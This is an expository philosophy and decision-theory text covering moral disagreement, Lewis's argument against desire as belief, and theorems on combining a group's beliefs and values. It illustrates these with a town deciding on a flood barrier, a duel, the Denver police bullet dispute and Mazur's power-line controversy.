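In 1977 the Australian philosopher John Mackie argued that the variety of moral opinion counts against moral facts. He admitted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, while moral codes reflect people's ways of life. People approve of monogamy, he argued, because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

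Tersman points out that Mackie's explanation could be true whether or not there are moral facts. A society might approve of monogamy out of habit and still be right about it. The explanation suggests only that we don't need moral facts to account for the disagreement, which is weaker than saying that there are none. A more direct argument needs a premise about how easy moral facts would be to discover:

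1. If there are moral facts, people in the best conditions for inquiry can come to know them, and so will tend to agree.
2. Some moral disagreements would continue even in those conditions.
3. So there are no moral facts, at least on the questions that people would still dispute.

A realist could reject step 1 and say that moral facts may be impossible to discover. Few realists want to say this, because a moral truth that nobody could know would be of little use. But a realist can say more modestly that people can discover some moral facts, and expect agreement only about those.

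Step 2 is a claim about how people would behave, and philosophers have looked for evidence for it. Richard Brandt, who also developed an informed-preference account, studied the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1950s. He concluded that some differences between their basic moral attitudes and those of white Americans didn't come from different beliefs about non-moral facts. More recently, John Doris and colleagues have drawn on research into violence in the United States by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that white Southerners were more likely than Northerners to accept a harsh response to a small insult. Cohen and Nisbett traced this to settlers from herding regions, where a man with a reputation for revenge was less likely to lose his cattle.

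Realists have several ways to explain such differences:

- Some disagreements are only apparent. Two societies that judge polygamy differently may live in different conditions and apply the same deeper principle.
- People may have different factual beliefs, or let their own interests influence their moral views.
- They may not have thought carefully enough about how their moral views fit together. Parfit added that people have pursued moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time.
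- Some moral questions may have no definite answer, in which case neither side is missing a fact.

These replies make it hard to show that any actual disagreement would survive ideal conditions. Philosophers don't agree on what those conditions are, since some regard emotion as a distortion and others think it helps people see what matters. But the replies explain some disagreements better than others. Utilitarians and followers of Kant have studied each other's arguments for generations, so it is hard to blame their disagreement on a lack of reflection. And if the questions that divide them had no definite answer, one would expect such careful people to have noticed and stopped arguing.

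Even if there is a truth about how bad a flood is, disagreement may prevent Ana from knowing it. Sarah McGrath argues that a person doesn't know something if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think the other person is wrong than to think she is wrong herself. By this principle, if Carla is as well informed and thoughtful as Ana, neither of them knows how bad a flood is. The principle casts doubt on opinions about hotly disputed questions, but not on the belief that pain is bad, which almost everyone shares. Philosophers dispute the principle itself, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to doubt it.

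William Tolhurst tried to extend the problem to every moral belief by considering merely possible disagreements. For any moral claim, he argued, there could be someone who has the same non-moral beliefs as its defender, reasons equally well and denies it. If that is enough to leave a belief unjustified, then no moral belief is justified. Parfit's man is a similar opponent in the debate about prudence, because he knows everything we know about pain and doesn't care. Tolhurst thought a realist's best reply was to claim a special ability to recognise moral truth, which the imaginary opponent lacks. This ability is close to the awareness Brentano described, and Tolhurst thought that anyone who appeals to it has a lot to explain.

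### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

If preferences were beliefs about goodness, it would be easy to see how they could be mistaken, because beliefs can be false. Ana would want the barrier because she was confident that building it would be good, and she would be wrong if it wouldn't be. The American philosopher David Lewis, who took Hume's side, set out a simple version of this idea in 1988 in order to refute it:

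V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is how much a rational person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(A is good) is how likely she thinks it is that A would be good. Lewis ignored degrees of goodness to keep things simple.

Suppose Fay thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the town will build the barrier and a 0.5 chance that building it would be good. She treats the two questions as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Then a councillor she trusts tells her, "If we don't build it, we'll be missing out on something good." This rules out the case in which the town doesn't build the barrier and building it wouldn't have been good. Fay learns nothing else, so she gives each of the other three cases a probability of 1/3.

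| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Town builds, and building is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Town builds, and building isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Town doesn't build, but building would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Town doesn't build, and building wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(building is good) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(building is good, given that the town builds) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two rows were equal before the remark, but now they differ. Lewis's thesis requires them to stay equal, given one further assumption that philosophers call Invariance. According to Invariance, learning that something is true doesn't change how much a person values it. The argument runs as follows:

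1. By the thesis, Fay now wants the barrier to degree P(building is good), which is 2/3.
2. If she learned that the town was going to build it, the thesis would still apply. She would then want it to degree P(building is good, given that the town builds), which is 1/2.
3. By Invariance, she must want it equally in both cases.
4. So the two probabilities must be equal, but they aren't.

Since nothing is wrong with the way Fay changed her probabilities, Lewis concluded that the thesis is false. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that it wouldn't help to say desire is only nearly equal, or proportional, to the probability of goodness. Other remarks could make the two probabilities differ much more.

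Some philosophers thought Lewis's result disastrous for anyone who believes in objective values. Graham Oddie called it a massive problem for realism about value. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that "good" in the thesis could also mean "will satisfy my considered desires". If Lewis's argument works, a rational person can't match her desires to her beliefs about what will satisfy her, so subjectivists have the same problem as realists.

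### Rejecting Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson think the mistake is in Invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which something's desirability is roughly how welcome news of it would be. News that a person already knows is neither good nor bad, so its desirability is zero. The desirabilities of survival and death, each multiplied by its probability, must therefore add up to zero.

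Suppose a patient thinks surviving an operation would be 1,000 units better than dying. If her chance of survival is 0.5, the news that she will survive is worth 500 and the news that she won't is worth −500. If her chance is 0.999, the good news is worth only 1 and the bad news −999. If she is certain to survive, the good news is worth nothing. The good news becomes less desirable only because survival becomes more likely, while she still thinks surviving is 1,000 units better than dying.

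This is a strong objection to Lewis's argument as he stated it, because he took the theory of desirability from Jeffrey. But it has an awkward consequence for the thesis. If Fay's desire for the barrier moves towards neutral as she becomes sure that the town will build it, her confidence that building it is good has to move too, which seems wrong if goodness is objective. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change, as when the zero on a scale moves, while her ranking of the possible outcomes stays the same. A realist can accept this about the strength of a desire, but less easily about the probability that something is good.

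Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities described in complete detail, including what would be good in them. He thought a person only has to follow the description to value such a possibility. If pain is the only good in a possibility and everyone in it will be in agony forever, she has to value it highly, even though she gives it almost no chance of being true. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this requires claims that refer to their own goodness, such as a complete description which states that it would itself be good. Someone can believe that the barrier would be good without having a view about such claims.

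*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) shows that the thesis and Invariance are compatible if we keep factual and evaluative claims separate. If a person treats the two kinds of claim as independent and learns only factual things, nothing she learns will change her view of what is good. The councillor's remark to Fay causes trouble because it mixes the two. But people often make such remarks, and Bradley and List accept that people sometimes connect facts and values. In those cases they would give up Invariance, since learning a fact can unsurprisingly change how good something seems.

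### From belief to expectation

The simple thesis also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on Invariance. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and are in danger of drowning. Anyone would be almost certain that Ann's survival would be good, so the probability that it would be good is perhaps 0.95. Both friends surviving would be about twice as desirable. By the thesis, the probability that this would be good should then be about 1.9, but no probability can be greater than 1.

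The trouble is that a probability measures how sure someone is that a thing is good, and not how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. This works like expected utility, with levels of goodness in place of utilities and probabilities that assume the thing happens:

V(A) = sum of (level of goodness × probability of that level, given A)

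Suppose the outcome has a goodness of 0 if both friends drown, 0.5 if one survives and 1 if both survive. If Bob has a 0.1 chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann, the value of Ann's survival is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.55. The value of both surviving is 1, nearly twice as much.

Broome thought that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept this formula. They disagree about what determines how good an outcome is, since Hume's followers think this ultimately depends on what people desire. Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Broome, but add that the levels of goodness have to change as a person learns more, because Jeffrey's desirabilities do.

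### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it depends on "A is good" meaning the same thing throughout. Some words, such as "I" and "here", refer to different things depending on the speaker. If what "good" refers to similarly depends on the speaker's state of mind, "building would be good" may express a different claim after the councillor's remark, so its probability needn't rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

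Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy. If Fay wants the barrier to degree 0.5, we can always find a claim with probability 0.5, such as that a coin will land heads, but that claim needn't have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories explain why "good" should vary. If calling something good means that the speaker approves of it, the claim changes with the speaker. If the right act is the one with the best consequences according to the agent's own probabilities, what counts as right changes with those probabilities.

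The drawback is that Ana and Carla might not contradict each other when one calls the barrier good and the other denies it. Hájek and Pettit reply that people usually assume they are built alike, so when their attitudes differ, they suspect that at least one of them has gone wrong. That assumption is reasonable for two councillors in the same town, but it gives no reason to suspect a mistake in someone built as differently as the man who ignores Tuesdays.

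### Campbell's objection and what survives

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, keeps Invariance and the fixed meaning of "good", and argues instead that Lewis had no right to treat "the town builds" and "building is good" as separate questions. Let H be the claim that something good happens. A rational person is certain that it would be good for something good to happen, so by the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. Averaging over the two, the value she puts on how things stand is just P(H). If she learns that the town will build the barrier, it becomes P(H, given that the town builds). Campbell concludes that the thesis implies

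P(A is good) = P(H, given A)

The probability that building is good is therefore already based on the assumption that the town builds, so learning that the town will build can't change that probability. The table of Fay's four cases treats the two questions as independent, so it is illegitimate if the thesis is true.

Lewis could reply with one of his earlier theorems. In 1976 he argued that no claim can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability, such as the probability of H given A. If so, no claim could serve as "A is good" in Campbell's equation, and the thesis is false anyway. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument, and that philosophers dispute the earlier theorem too. Both points are true, but the thesis survives this argument only if those philosophers are right.

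There is a simpler way to avoid the contradiction. Huw Price suggested that a person's desire for something equals the probability that it is good given that it happens. In Fay's case, this is 1/2 both before and after the remark, so Invariance holds. Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to

V(A) = P(G, given A)

where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He raised no formal objection to this formula and called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". He rejected it because it implies that rational people all want the same thing, G, and can differ only over how to get it. The opponent he had meant to refute thought that beliefs about goodness determine desires, but that rational people with the same evidence could still want different things.

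Lewis's theorem therefore doesn't count against the strongest kind of realism about value. On that view, Ana and Carla cannot both be rational, because they have the same beliefs about the river and the damage but want different things. The theorem also doesn't affect Brentano's view, since he never said that a preference was a belief. He thought a preference could be correct in its own right, as fear of a tiger can be. If a flood is as bad as Ana thinks, Carla's preference is incorrect even if it is only a desire.

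## Combining the beliefs and values of a group

A council usually has to decide about a flood barrier before anyone has shown whether Ana or Carla is right about how bad a flood is. It can try to combine the councillors' views, and there is a good case for combining their beliefs in one way and their values in another. A hydrologist knows more about the river than the councillors, so her probability of a flood should count for more than theirs. But her expertise gives her no extra say over how much the riverside streets matter, so the councillors might count equally on that question. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe choosing a group's beliefs as a problem about knowledge and choosing its values as an ethical problem. They see no reason why a single theorem should solve both.

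Suppose the hydrologist agrees with Ana that the chance of a flood is 0.4. Ana and Ben count a flood as a loss of 100 and Carla counts it as a loss of 60, so the average is about 87. The council's expected loss is then 0.4 × 87, or about 35, which is more than the barrier's cost of 30. It builds, although Ben and Carla would both have voted against. (Averaging the losses assumes that a unit means the same for each councillor, which is already a decision about how much each of them counts.)

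### A conflict with unanimity

Economists usually want group decisions to obey the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does. It sounds too obvious to cause trouble. But Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that it clashes with separate rules for beliefs and values. They considered groups that maximise expected utility, as their members do, and imposed four conditions:

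1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. If all the members share a belief, the group has it too.
4. The group never chooses an option when every member would prefer another one.

The only way to meet all four is to let one member's beliefs dictate the group's, whatever the other members think.

A small example shows where the conflict comes from. The council can afford one new building. Ana wants a library and Ben wants a sports hall, and each gets a utility of 1 from the preferred building and 0 from the other. Ana still thinks the chance of a flood is 0.4, and Ben thinks it is 0.2. The council could build the library if there is a flood and the hall if there isn't, or it could hold a lottery with a 30% chance of the library and a 70% chance of the hall.

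Ana prefers to base the choice on whether the river floods, because she thinks this gives the library a 40% chance. Ben agrees, because he thinks it gives the hall an 80% chance. By the Pareto principle, the council should prefer it too. But if the council values the two buildings equally, it has no reason to prefer either method, whatever it believes about the river. To prefer the river method, it must either favour the library and think the chance of a flood is above 30%, or favour the hall and think the chance is below 30%.

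Ana and Ben would also agree if the lottery gave the library any other chance between 20% and 40%. So a council that favours the library has to put the chance of a flood at 40% or more, and one that favours the hall has to put it at 20% or less. Now suppose Ana and Ben would both like a tax refund. They would both prefer a lottery that gives them any chance above 40% of a refund to a refund that they get only if the river floods. The council therefore can't put the chance of a flood above 40%, and a similar argument shows that it can't go below 20%. So it must adopt either Ana's probability and her preference for the library, or Ben's probability and his preference for the hall.

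Letting the group's beliefs depend on its members' values doesn't solve the problem, as Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Suppose the group's ranking must obey both the Pareto principle and the axioms of expected utility that the members obey. If the group is two people who differ in both beliefs and values, its ranking must be identical to one of theirs. In a larger group, the ranking must still rely on one member's beliefs alone if no member's utilities can be calculated as a weighted sum of the others'.

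Even a dictatorship can't satisfy a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer an option if at least one member does and nobody prefers the alternative. If the lottery gives the library exactly a 40% chance, Ana is indifferent between the two methods and Ben prefers the river. The principle requires the council to prefer the river, but a council that copies Ana is indifferent. A council that copies Ben has the same problem when the library's chance is 20%.

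Mongin did find that a group can avoid this problem by letting its utilities vary with the state of the world. The council could then add up Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. Letting the river decide would score 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the 30% lottery 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so the council would prefer to let the river decide, as Ana and Ben both do. But it would be acting as though a library were worth twice as much as a hall in a flood and only three-quarters as much in dry weather, which nobody on the council believes. Its choices would also no longer reveal what it thinks about the river, for the same reason that Gus's bets didn't reveal his beliefs.

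### The duel

Most writers have responded by questioning the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. In the version in Dietrich (2021), *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, the men, whom we can call Ivan and Jack, have the following beliefs and utilities. Not fighting has a utility of 0 for both.

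| | Ivan | Jack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if Ivan wins | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility if Jack wins | −5 | 1 | −2 |
| Chance that Ivan is stronger, so Ivan wins | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Jack is stronger, so Jack wins | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Chance that Jack has a better weapon, so Jack wins | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

Ivan is afraid of dying, but he is so confident of winning that his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 − (5 × 0.15) = 0.1. Jack cares only about winning, so his is 0.85. Both therefore want to fight. But if we average their utilities and their beliefs separately, the expected utility of the duel is (0.5 × 0.5) − (2 × 0.5) = −0.75, so as a group they should prefer not to fight.

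This is spurious unanimity, like that of the two residents who signed the same petition because they had opposite hopes and opposite forecasts for house prices. Ivan and Jack can't both be right about who will win. If Ivan shared Jack's beliefs, his expected utility from the duel would be 0.15 − (5 × 0.85) = −4.1, and he would decline the duel.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a more peaceful example. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-growing one. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear, and support the bridge because they expect it to bring in enough foreign goods and businesses to make that happen. The others love the old way of life, and support the bridge because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses.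 Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their unanimous support as a reason to build.

Mongin thinks that a group's decision-maker needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The Pareto principle lets her use only the members' preferences and the reasons behind them. When those reasons conflict, she can't combine them without a further principle for choosing between them. Mongin doesn't conclude that she should oppose the bridge, since she may have good reasons of her own to want it.

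Mongin extends the argument to cases in which everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the bridge is worth having overall. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious too. That is harder to accept, because many ordinary political compromises look like this. Both groups will get exactly what they expected, whereas in the original story at least one group will find out that it was wrong about the bridge and wish it had objected.

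### Limiting the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues proposed applying the principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter. If all the members are indifferent between two options and agree how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, the group must be indifferent too. Ivan and Jack disagree about who will win, so their wish to fight no longer binds the group. Ana and Ben disagree about the river, so the council can value both buildings equally and ignore their shared preference for letting the river decide.

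This restricted principle allows compromise. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group which maximises expected utility satisfies it exactly when the group's utilities and probabilities are each a weighted sum of the members' own. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the principle applies only where the members' probabilities already agree.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people may reasonably trade because their tastes differ, since tastes can't be wrong, but that a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests somebody has made a mistake. They would therefore respect a unanimous preference only if everyone could still have that preference while sharing a single belief.

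The original duel fails this test. Each man counts dying as −5, so each needs a better than five-in-six chance of winning, and no shared belief can give both men that chance. But Dietrich's version passes. If both men thought Ivan had an 85% chance, Ivan's expected utility would be 0.1 and Jack's 0.15, because Jack doesn't mind dying. So a choice can pass the test even when the people making it hold opposite beliefs. The test also relies on the claim that tastes can't be wrong, which Brentano and Parfit would have disputed for at least some preferences. One could defend the test without that claim by arguing that people should be free to act on their own tastes even if some are mistaken.

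Agreement in beliefs can be misleading too. Mongin imagines an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white one. If both answer 10%, any kind of average is 10%. But the observer can work out that both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

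Hylland and Zeckhauser's third condition is therefore too strong when members have different private information. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would correct their own. So a council with two experts should let them compare their evidence before it averages anything.

### When the group learns something

Averaging probabilities also causes trouble when everyone learns the same thing. Under Bayes' rule, a person who has ruled out some possibilities scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, until they add up to 1. Suppose Ivan and Jack learn that Jack doesn't have a better weapon, which Ivan had given a probability of 0.9 and Jack 0.3. Ivan's estimate of his own chance of winning rises from 0.85 to 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94. Jack's estimate of Ivan's chance rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.3, or 0.5, and both still want to fight.

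The group's verdict depends on whether Ivan and Jack average their probabilities before or after updating on the news. If they average first, the group's probabilities for the two remaining possibilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Updating by Bayes' rule raises these to 0.83 and 0.17, which makes the duel worth about 0.08. If they update first, their probabilities for the first possibility are 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72 and make the duel worth −0.19.

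The results differ because Ivan had expected the news more than Jack had. Ivan thought it 90% likely that Jack had no better weapon, while Jack thought it only 30% likely. Updating the average therefore gives Ivan's new opinion three times as much weight as Jack's. Averaging the new opinions gives them equal weight, as though the group had learned nothing from the news about which of them was better informed.

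Dietrich points out that a group that violates Bayes' rule can't make stable plans, and that someone could influence its decision by delaying information. He adds that letting the weights change with the members' current beliefs and values doesn't solve the problem unless one member's beliefs get all the weight.

A geometric average does solve it. For two people who count equally, we multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and scale the results so that they add to 1. For the three possibilities in the duel, the square roots are 0.357, 0.087 and 0.265, which add to 0.708. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.50, 0.12 and 0.37.

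| Method | Chance that Ivan wins, after the news | Value of the duel to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, then update | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Update, then ordinary average | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Geometric average, in either order | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The geometric average comes out the same whether we update before or after averaging, because updating divides all of a person's remaining probabilities by the same number. This multiplies every square root by the same factor, which cancels when we scale the results to add up to 1.

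Dietrich proved that, for groups which maximise expected utility, this is the only kind of averaging that meets three conditions:

- When everyone learns something, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- If all the members have exactly the same beliefs about everything, and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- The group's preferences never jump in response to a tiny change in the members' preferences.

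The group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, while its probability for each state s is proportional to

p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × …

where p₁(s) is the first member's probability for s and w₁ is the weight on her beliefs. None of these weights is negative, and they add up to 1. They can depend on the members' values but not on their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that there is at least one state which every member thinks possible, and it fails if there are exactly two states.

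Dietrich makes the second condition weaker than the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In his example, everybody is confident that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think that government advisers predicted this and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. A preference based on this shared belief would satisfy the restricted principle, but the agreement behind it is partly a coincidence. Dietrich excludes such cases by requiring the members to agree about everything, including what the advisers said.

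A drawback of the geometric average is that its results depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we treat "Jack is stronger" and "Jack has a better weapon" as a single possibility, the geometric average gives each man exactly a 0.5 chance of winning. If we keep them apart, Ivan's chance is 0.504. The ordinary average gives 0.5 either way. The difference here is tiny, but a group's forecast shouldn't depend on how someone lists the possibilities. Dietrich replies that people often change their own probabilities when they notice a new possibility, so the ordinary average isn't stable in practice either.

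The geometric average also gives every member with any weight a veto, because a single probability of 0 makes the product 0. This is useful if an engineer has checked a dam and knows that it can't have burst, but dangerous if she is merely overconfident. Neither kind of average treats these cases differently, which supports Pivato and Tchouante's view that the right way to combine beliefs depends on the situation.

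Pivato and Tchouante offer a way to settle the values first. People with very different beliefs still give some events nearly the same probability. For instance, Ana and Ben disagree about how high the river will rise, but they would probably both give about a 50% chance that the digit in the sixth decimal place of its height in metres will be even. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on events of roughly this kind. They show that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, while its beliefs about the river can come from any source, such as a hydrologist.

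### Respecting what people choose

The case for keeping the full Pareto principle is that people are entitled to run their own affairs. If every resident wants the barrier, it seems arrogant for the council to refuse because the residents' reasons conflict.

Mongin answers that this argument confuses what people decide with what they prefer. Everybody might vote for the same candidate even though some prefer someone else, for example because they think their favourite can't win. A democrat can hold that the unanimous vote should stand, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the voters' preferences weren't unanimous. The right to decide is therefore separate from the Pareto principle, and Mongin doesn't think spurious unanimity is a good enough reason to give up that right. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that anyone should stop the duel, only that society shouldn't use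 the men's agreement to justify it.

This is a good reply when people are deciding for themselves, or when a council has promised to follow a vote. It is less convincing when officials choose on the residents' behalf and overrule all of them, relying on a forecast that some or all of the residents reject. The council would do better to publish the hydrologist's forecast, tell the residents that they disagree about the facts, and ask them again. If they all still want the barrier after accepting the same forecast, even the restricted principle supports building it. If they don't, the council has avoided a decision that some of them would have regretted.

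Another defence of the full Pareto principle is that beliefs are hard to infer from choices. Fay and Gus make the same bets with different beliefs, so an observer who sees only people's choices can't always tell whether their unanimity is spurious. Dietrich finds in Yves Sprumont's work a strongly behaviourist view on which this is a reason to reject the idea of spurious unanimity and return to the full principle.

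But a council can ask people why they signed a petition, and can learn that they expect opposite results without knowing their exact probabilities. The behaviourist is right that some cases of spurious unanimity will go unnoticed, but that isn't a reason to ignore the ones people openly explain.

### When members reserve judgement

The theorems so far assume that everyone assigns an exact probability to every event. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who can give only a range of probabilities. Such a person calls one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every probability in her range. Otherwise she may reserve judgement.

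Kurata and Nakamura thought a group should take account of this reluctance. They considered the rule that if no member is willing to call X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't call it that either. This rule leads to an even more severe result, though it sounds as harmless as the Pareto principle.

In their example, two politicians are considering a reform. Keeping things as they are has a utility of 0 for both. The reform's effects depend on international affairs, which may turn out in one of two ways:

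| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First politician's utility from the reform | 30 | −70 |
| Second politician's utility from the reform | −70 | 30 |
| Average | −20 | −20 |

Both politicians think the chance of outcome A is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, the reform's expected utility for the first politician is (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 70) = 10, so she won't judge the status quo to be at least as good. At 0.2, its expected utility for the second politician is also 10, so he won't either. Under the rule, the group must not make that judgment. But the reform's average utility is −20 whether or not A occurs, so a group that gives the two politicians equal weight should clearly keep the status quo.

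The politicians have the same range of beliefs, but each doubts the status quo because of a different end of that range. Kurata and Nakamura treat this as another case of spurious unanimity. They prove that, if the members' tastes are different enough, the group can give weight to more than one member's tastes only if those members share a single exact probability, not just a range of probabilities. Otherwise, one member's tastes determine the group's.

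They therefore limit the rule to choices on which the members' tastes agree. Suppose that both politicians would get 30 from the reform under outcome A and −70 under outcome B, so that it is worth having only if the chance of A is above 0.7. The first politician puts this chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is willing to call the reform at least as good as the status quo, and since they want the same things, the group can learn something about the evidence from this. The limited rule prevents the group from adopting a probability of 0.8 and backing the reform. If we take any probability that the first politician finds plausible and any that the second finds plausible, the group's range must include at least one weighted average of the two. For example, since the first finds 0.6 plausible and the second finds 0.3 plausible, the group must treat some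 probability between 0.3 and 0.6 as plausible. The group can then give weight to both politicians' tastes, even where those tastes conflict.

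## Decision procedures that take values as input

The rules for combining a group's beliefs and values require numbers as input. A council that wants to use such a rule must first get those numbers from people, so it has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers. Two researchers tried this in Denver in the 1970s, during a public argument about police bullets.

### The Denver police bullets

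In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because it thought they were too unlikely to stop a wounded person from shooting back. Its chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He said it would flatten on impact, which would make it better at stopping people and less likely to pass through them or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and would cause worse injuries. The dispute produced a draft law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library, 1974). The city held public hearings, and both sides looked to ballistics experts for support.

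Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond, a psychologist, and his colleague Leonard Adelman stepped in. The two noticed that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet does with what the police should want it to do. Policymakers were acting as ballistics experts without the training, and ballistics experts were making policy, which they did badly. Hammond and Adelman divided up the work:

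1. Policymakers said what mattered to them about a bullet. They named three things: how well it stops someone from firing back, how likely it is to injure that person seriously, and how likely it is to harm bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each of the three.
3. Hammond and Adelman gave the three aims equal weight and combined the weights with the experts' ratings.
4. They recommended a bullet that was better at stopping people than the old one, and less likely to injure them seriously or to threaten bystanders.

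The police and the city council both accepted the recommendation, and officers began using the new bullet.

The procedure succeeded partly because the new bullet beat the old one on all three aims. Anyone who cared about those aims would prefer it to the old one, however they weighted them. Nobody in Denver had to decide how many extra serious injuries were worth accepting for a given gain in stopping power. The weights could affect only the choice between the new bullet and the other candidates.

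Equal weights can also be less balanced than they look. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded, so the two could hardly be told apart. If two of three aims rise and fall together, giving each aim a third of the weight puts two-thirds on whatever those two have in common and only a third on stopping power. If the policymakers had instead listed a single aim called "avoiding harm", equal weights would have put half on that aim and half on stopping power. Whoever lists the aims therefore influences the result before anyone assigns weights.

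Adelman later concluded that policymakers should be responsible for value judgements and technical experts for factual ones. Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, rejects this division because of inductive risk. A ballistics expert who is unsure how often a bullet kills still has to give a rating. But if he gives a range instead, Hammond and Adelman's arithmetic can show whether any value in that range would change the choice of bullet. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* similarly argues for explicit methods of handling scientific uncertainty, and claims that neglecting them leads people to confuse facts with values and causes needless disputes.

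### Getting opponents to say what they dispute

Denver's experts were at least willing to fill in the ratings. The sociologist Allan Mazur tried to find out whether a referee could get experts who disliked each other to state their factual disagreements separately from their politics. He describes the attempt in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter he adapted from his article with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker. Marino and Becker had taken one side of the dispute, arguing at public hearings in New York that the electric and magnetic fields around new high-voltage power lines might harm people living nearby.

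Mazur wrote to Marino and Becker and to four experts who thought the fields harmless, and asked them all to help list the facts in dispute. Marino and Becker first claimed that the fields can affect the human body, that they probably will, and that nobody can show the likely effects to be safe. The other experts complained that no experiment could refute such claims, since it is practically impossible to prove that something has no effect of any kind. Marino and Becker then claimed instead that people who lived with the fields for as little as five years would differ from similar people elsewhere in growth, stress, heart and nervous function, and behaviour, and they listed specific measurements for each.

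One expert still found the revised list almost impossible to judge, but two others found it specific enough to disagree with. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding between the two sides, who had been arguing for about three years with hardly any direct contact. Marino and Becker thought one of their opponents had called effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur he had never held that view.

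Mazur then tried to arrange a debate before a panel of scientific judges, but the experts who defended the power lines refused. Some objected to the adversarial format, and others worried that a debate would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, so the people involved may have little interest in settling the facts. He still thought the exercise worthwhile for people who hadn't yet taken a side.

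### Which values lead to which choice

When no option is best in every respect, a procedure can still report which values favour which option. Suppose a council is choosing between two flood defences and an engineer scores each from 0 to 100. Option X gets 90 for safety and 20 for saving money. Option Y gets 60 and 70. If w is the share of the weight that someone puts on safety, with the rest on saving money, the totals are

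X: 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w

Y: 60w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 10w

X wins when 80w is greater than 50, so when w is above 0.625.

| Weight on safety | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41 | 67 | Y |
| 0.6 | 62 | 64 | Y |
| 0.625 | 63.75 | 63.75 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 76 | 62 | X |

If the councillors' weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, they all favour Y. They can leave their dispute about safety unresolved, even if one of them cares twice as much about it as another. They don't have to reveal their exact weights, as long as each can say that hers is below 0.625.

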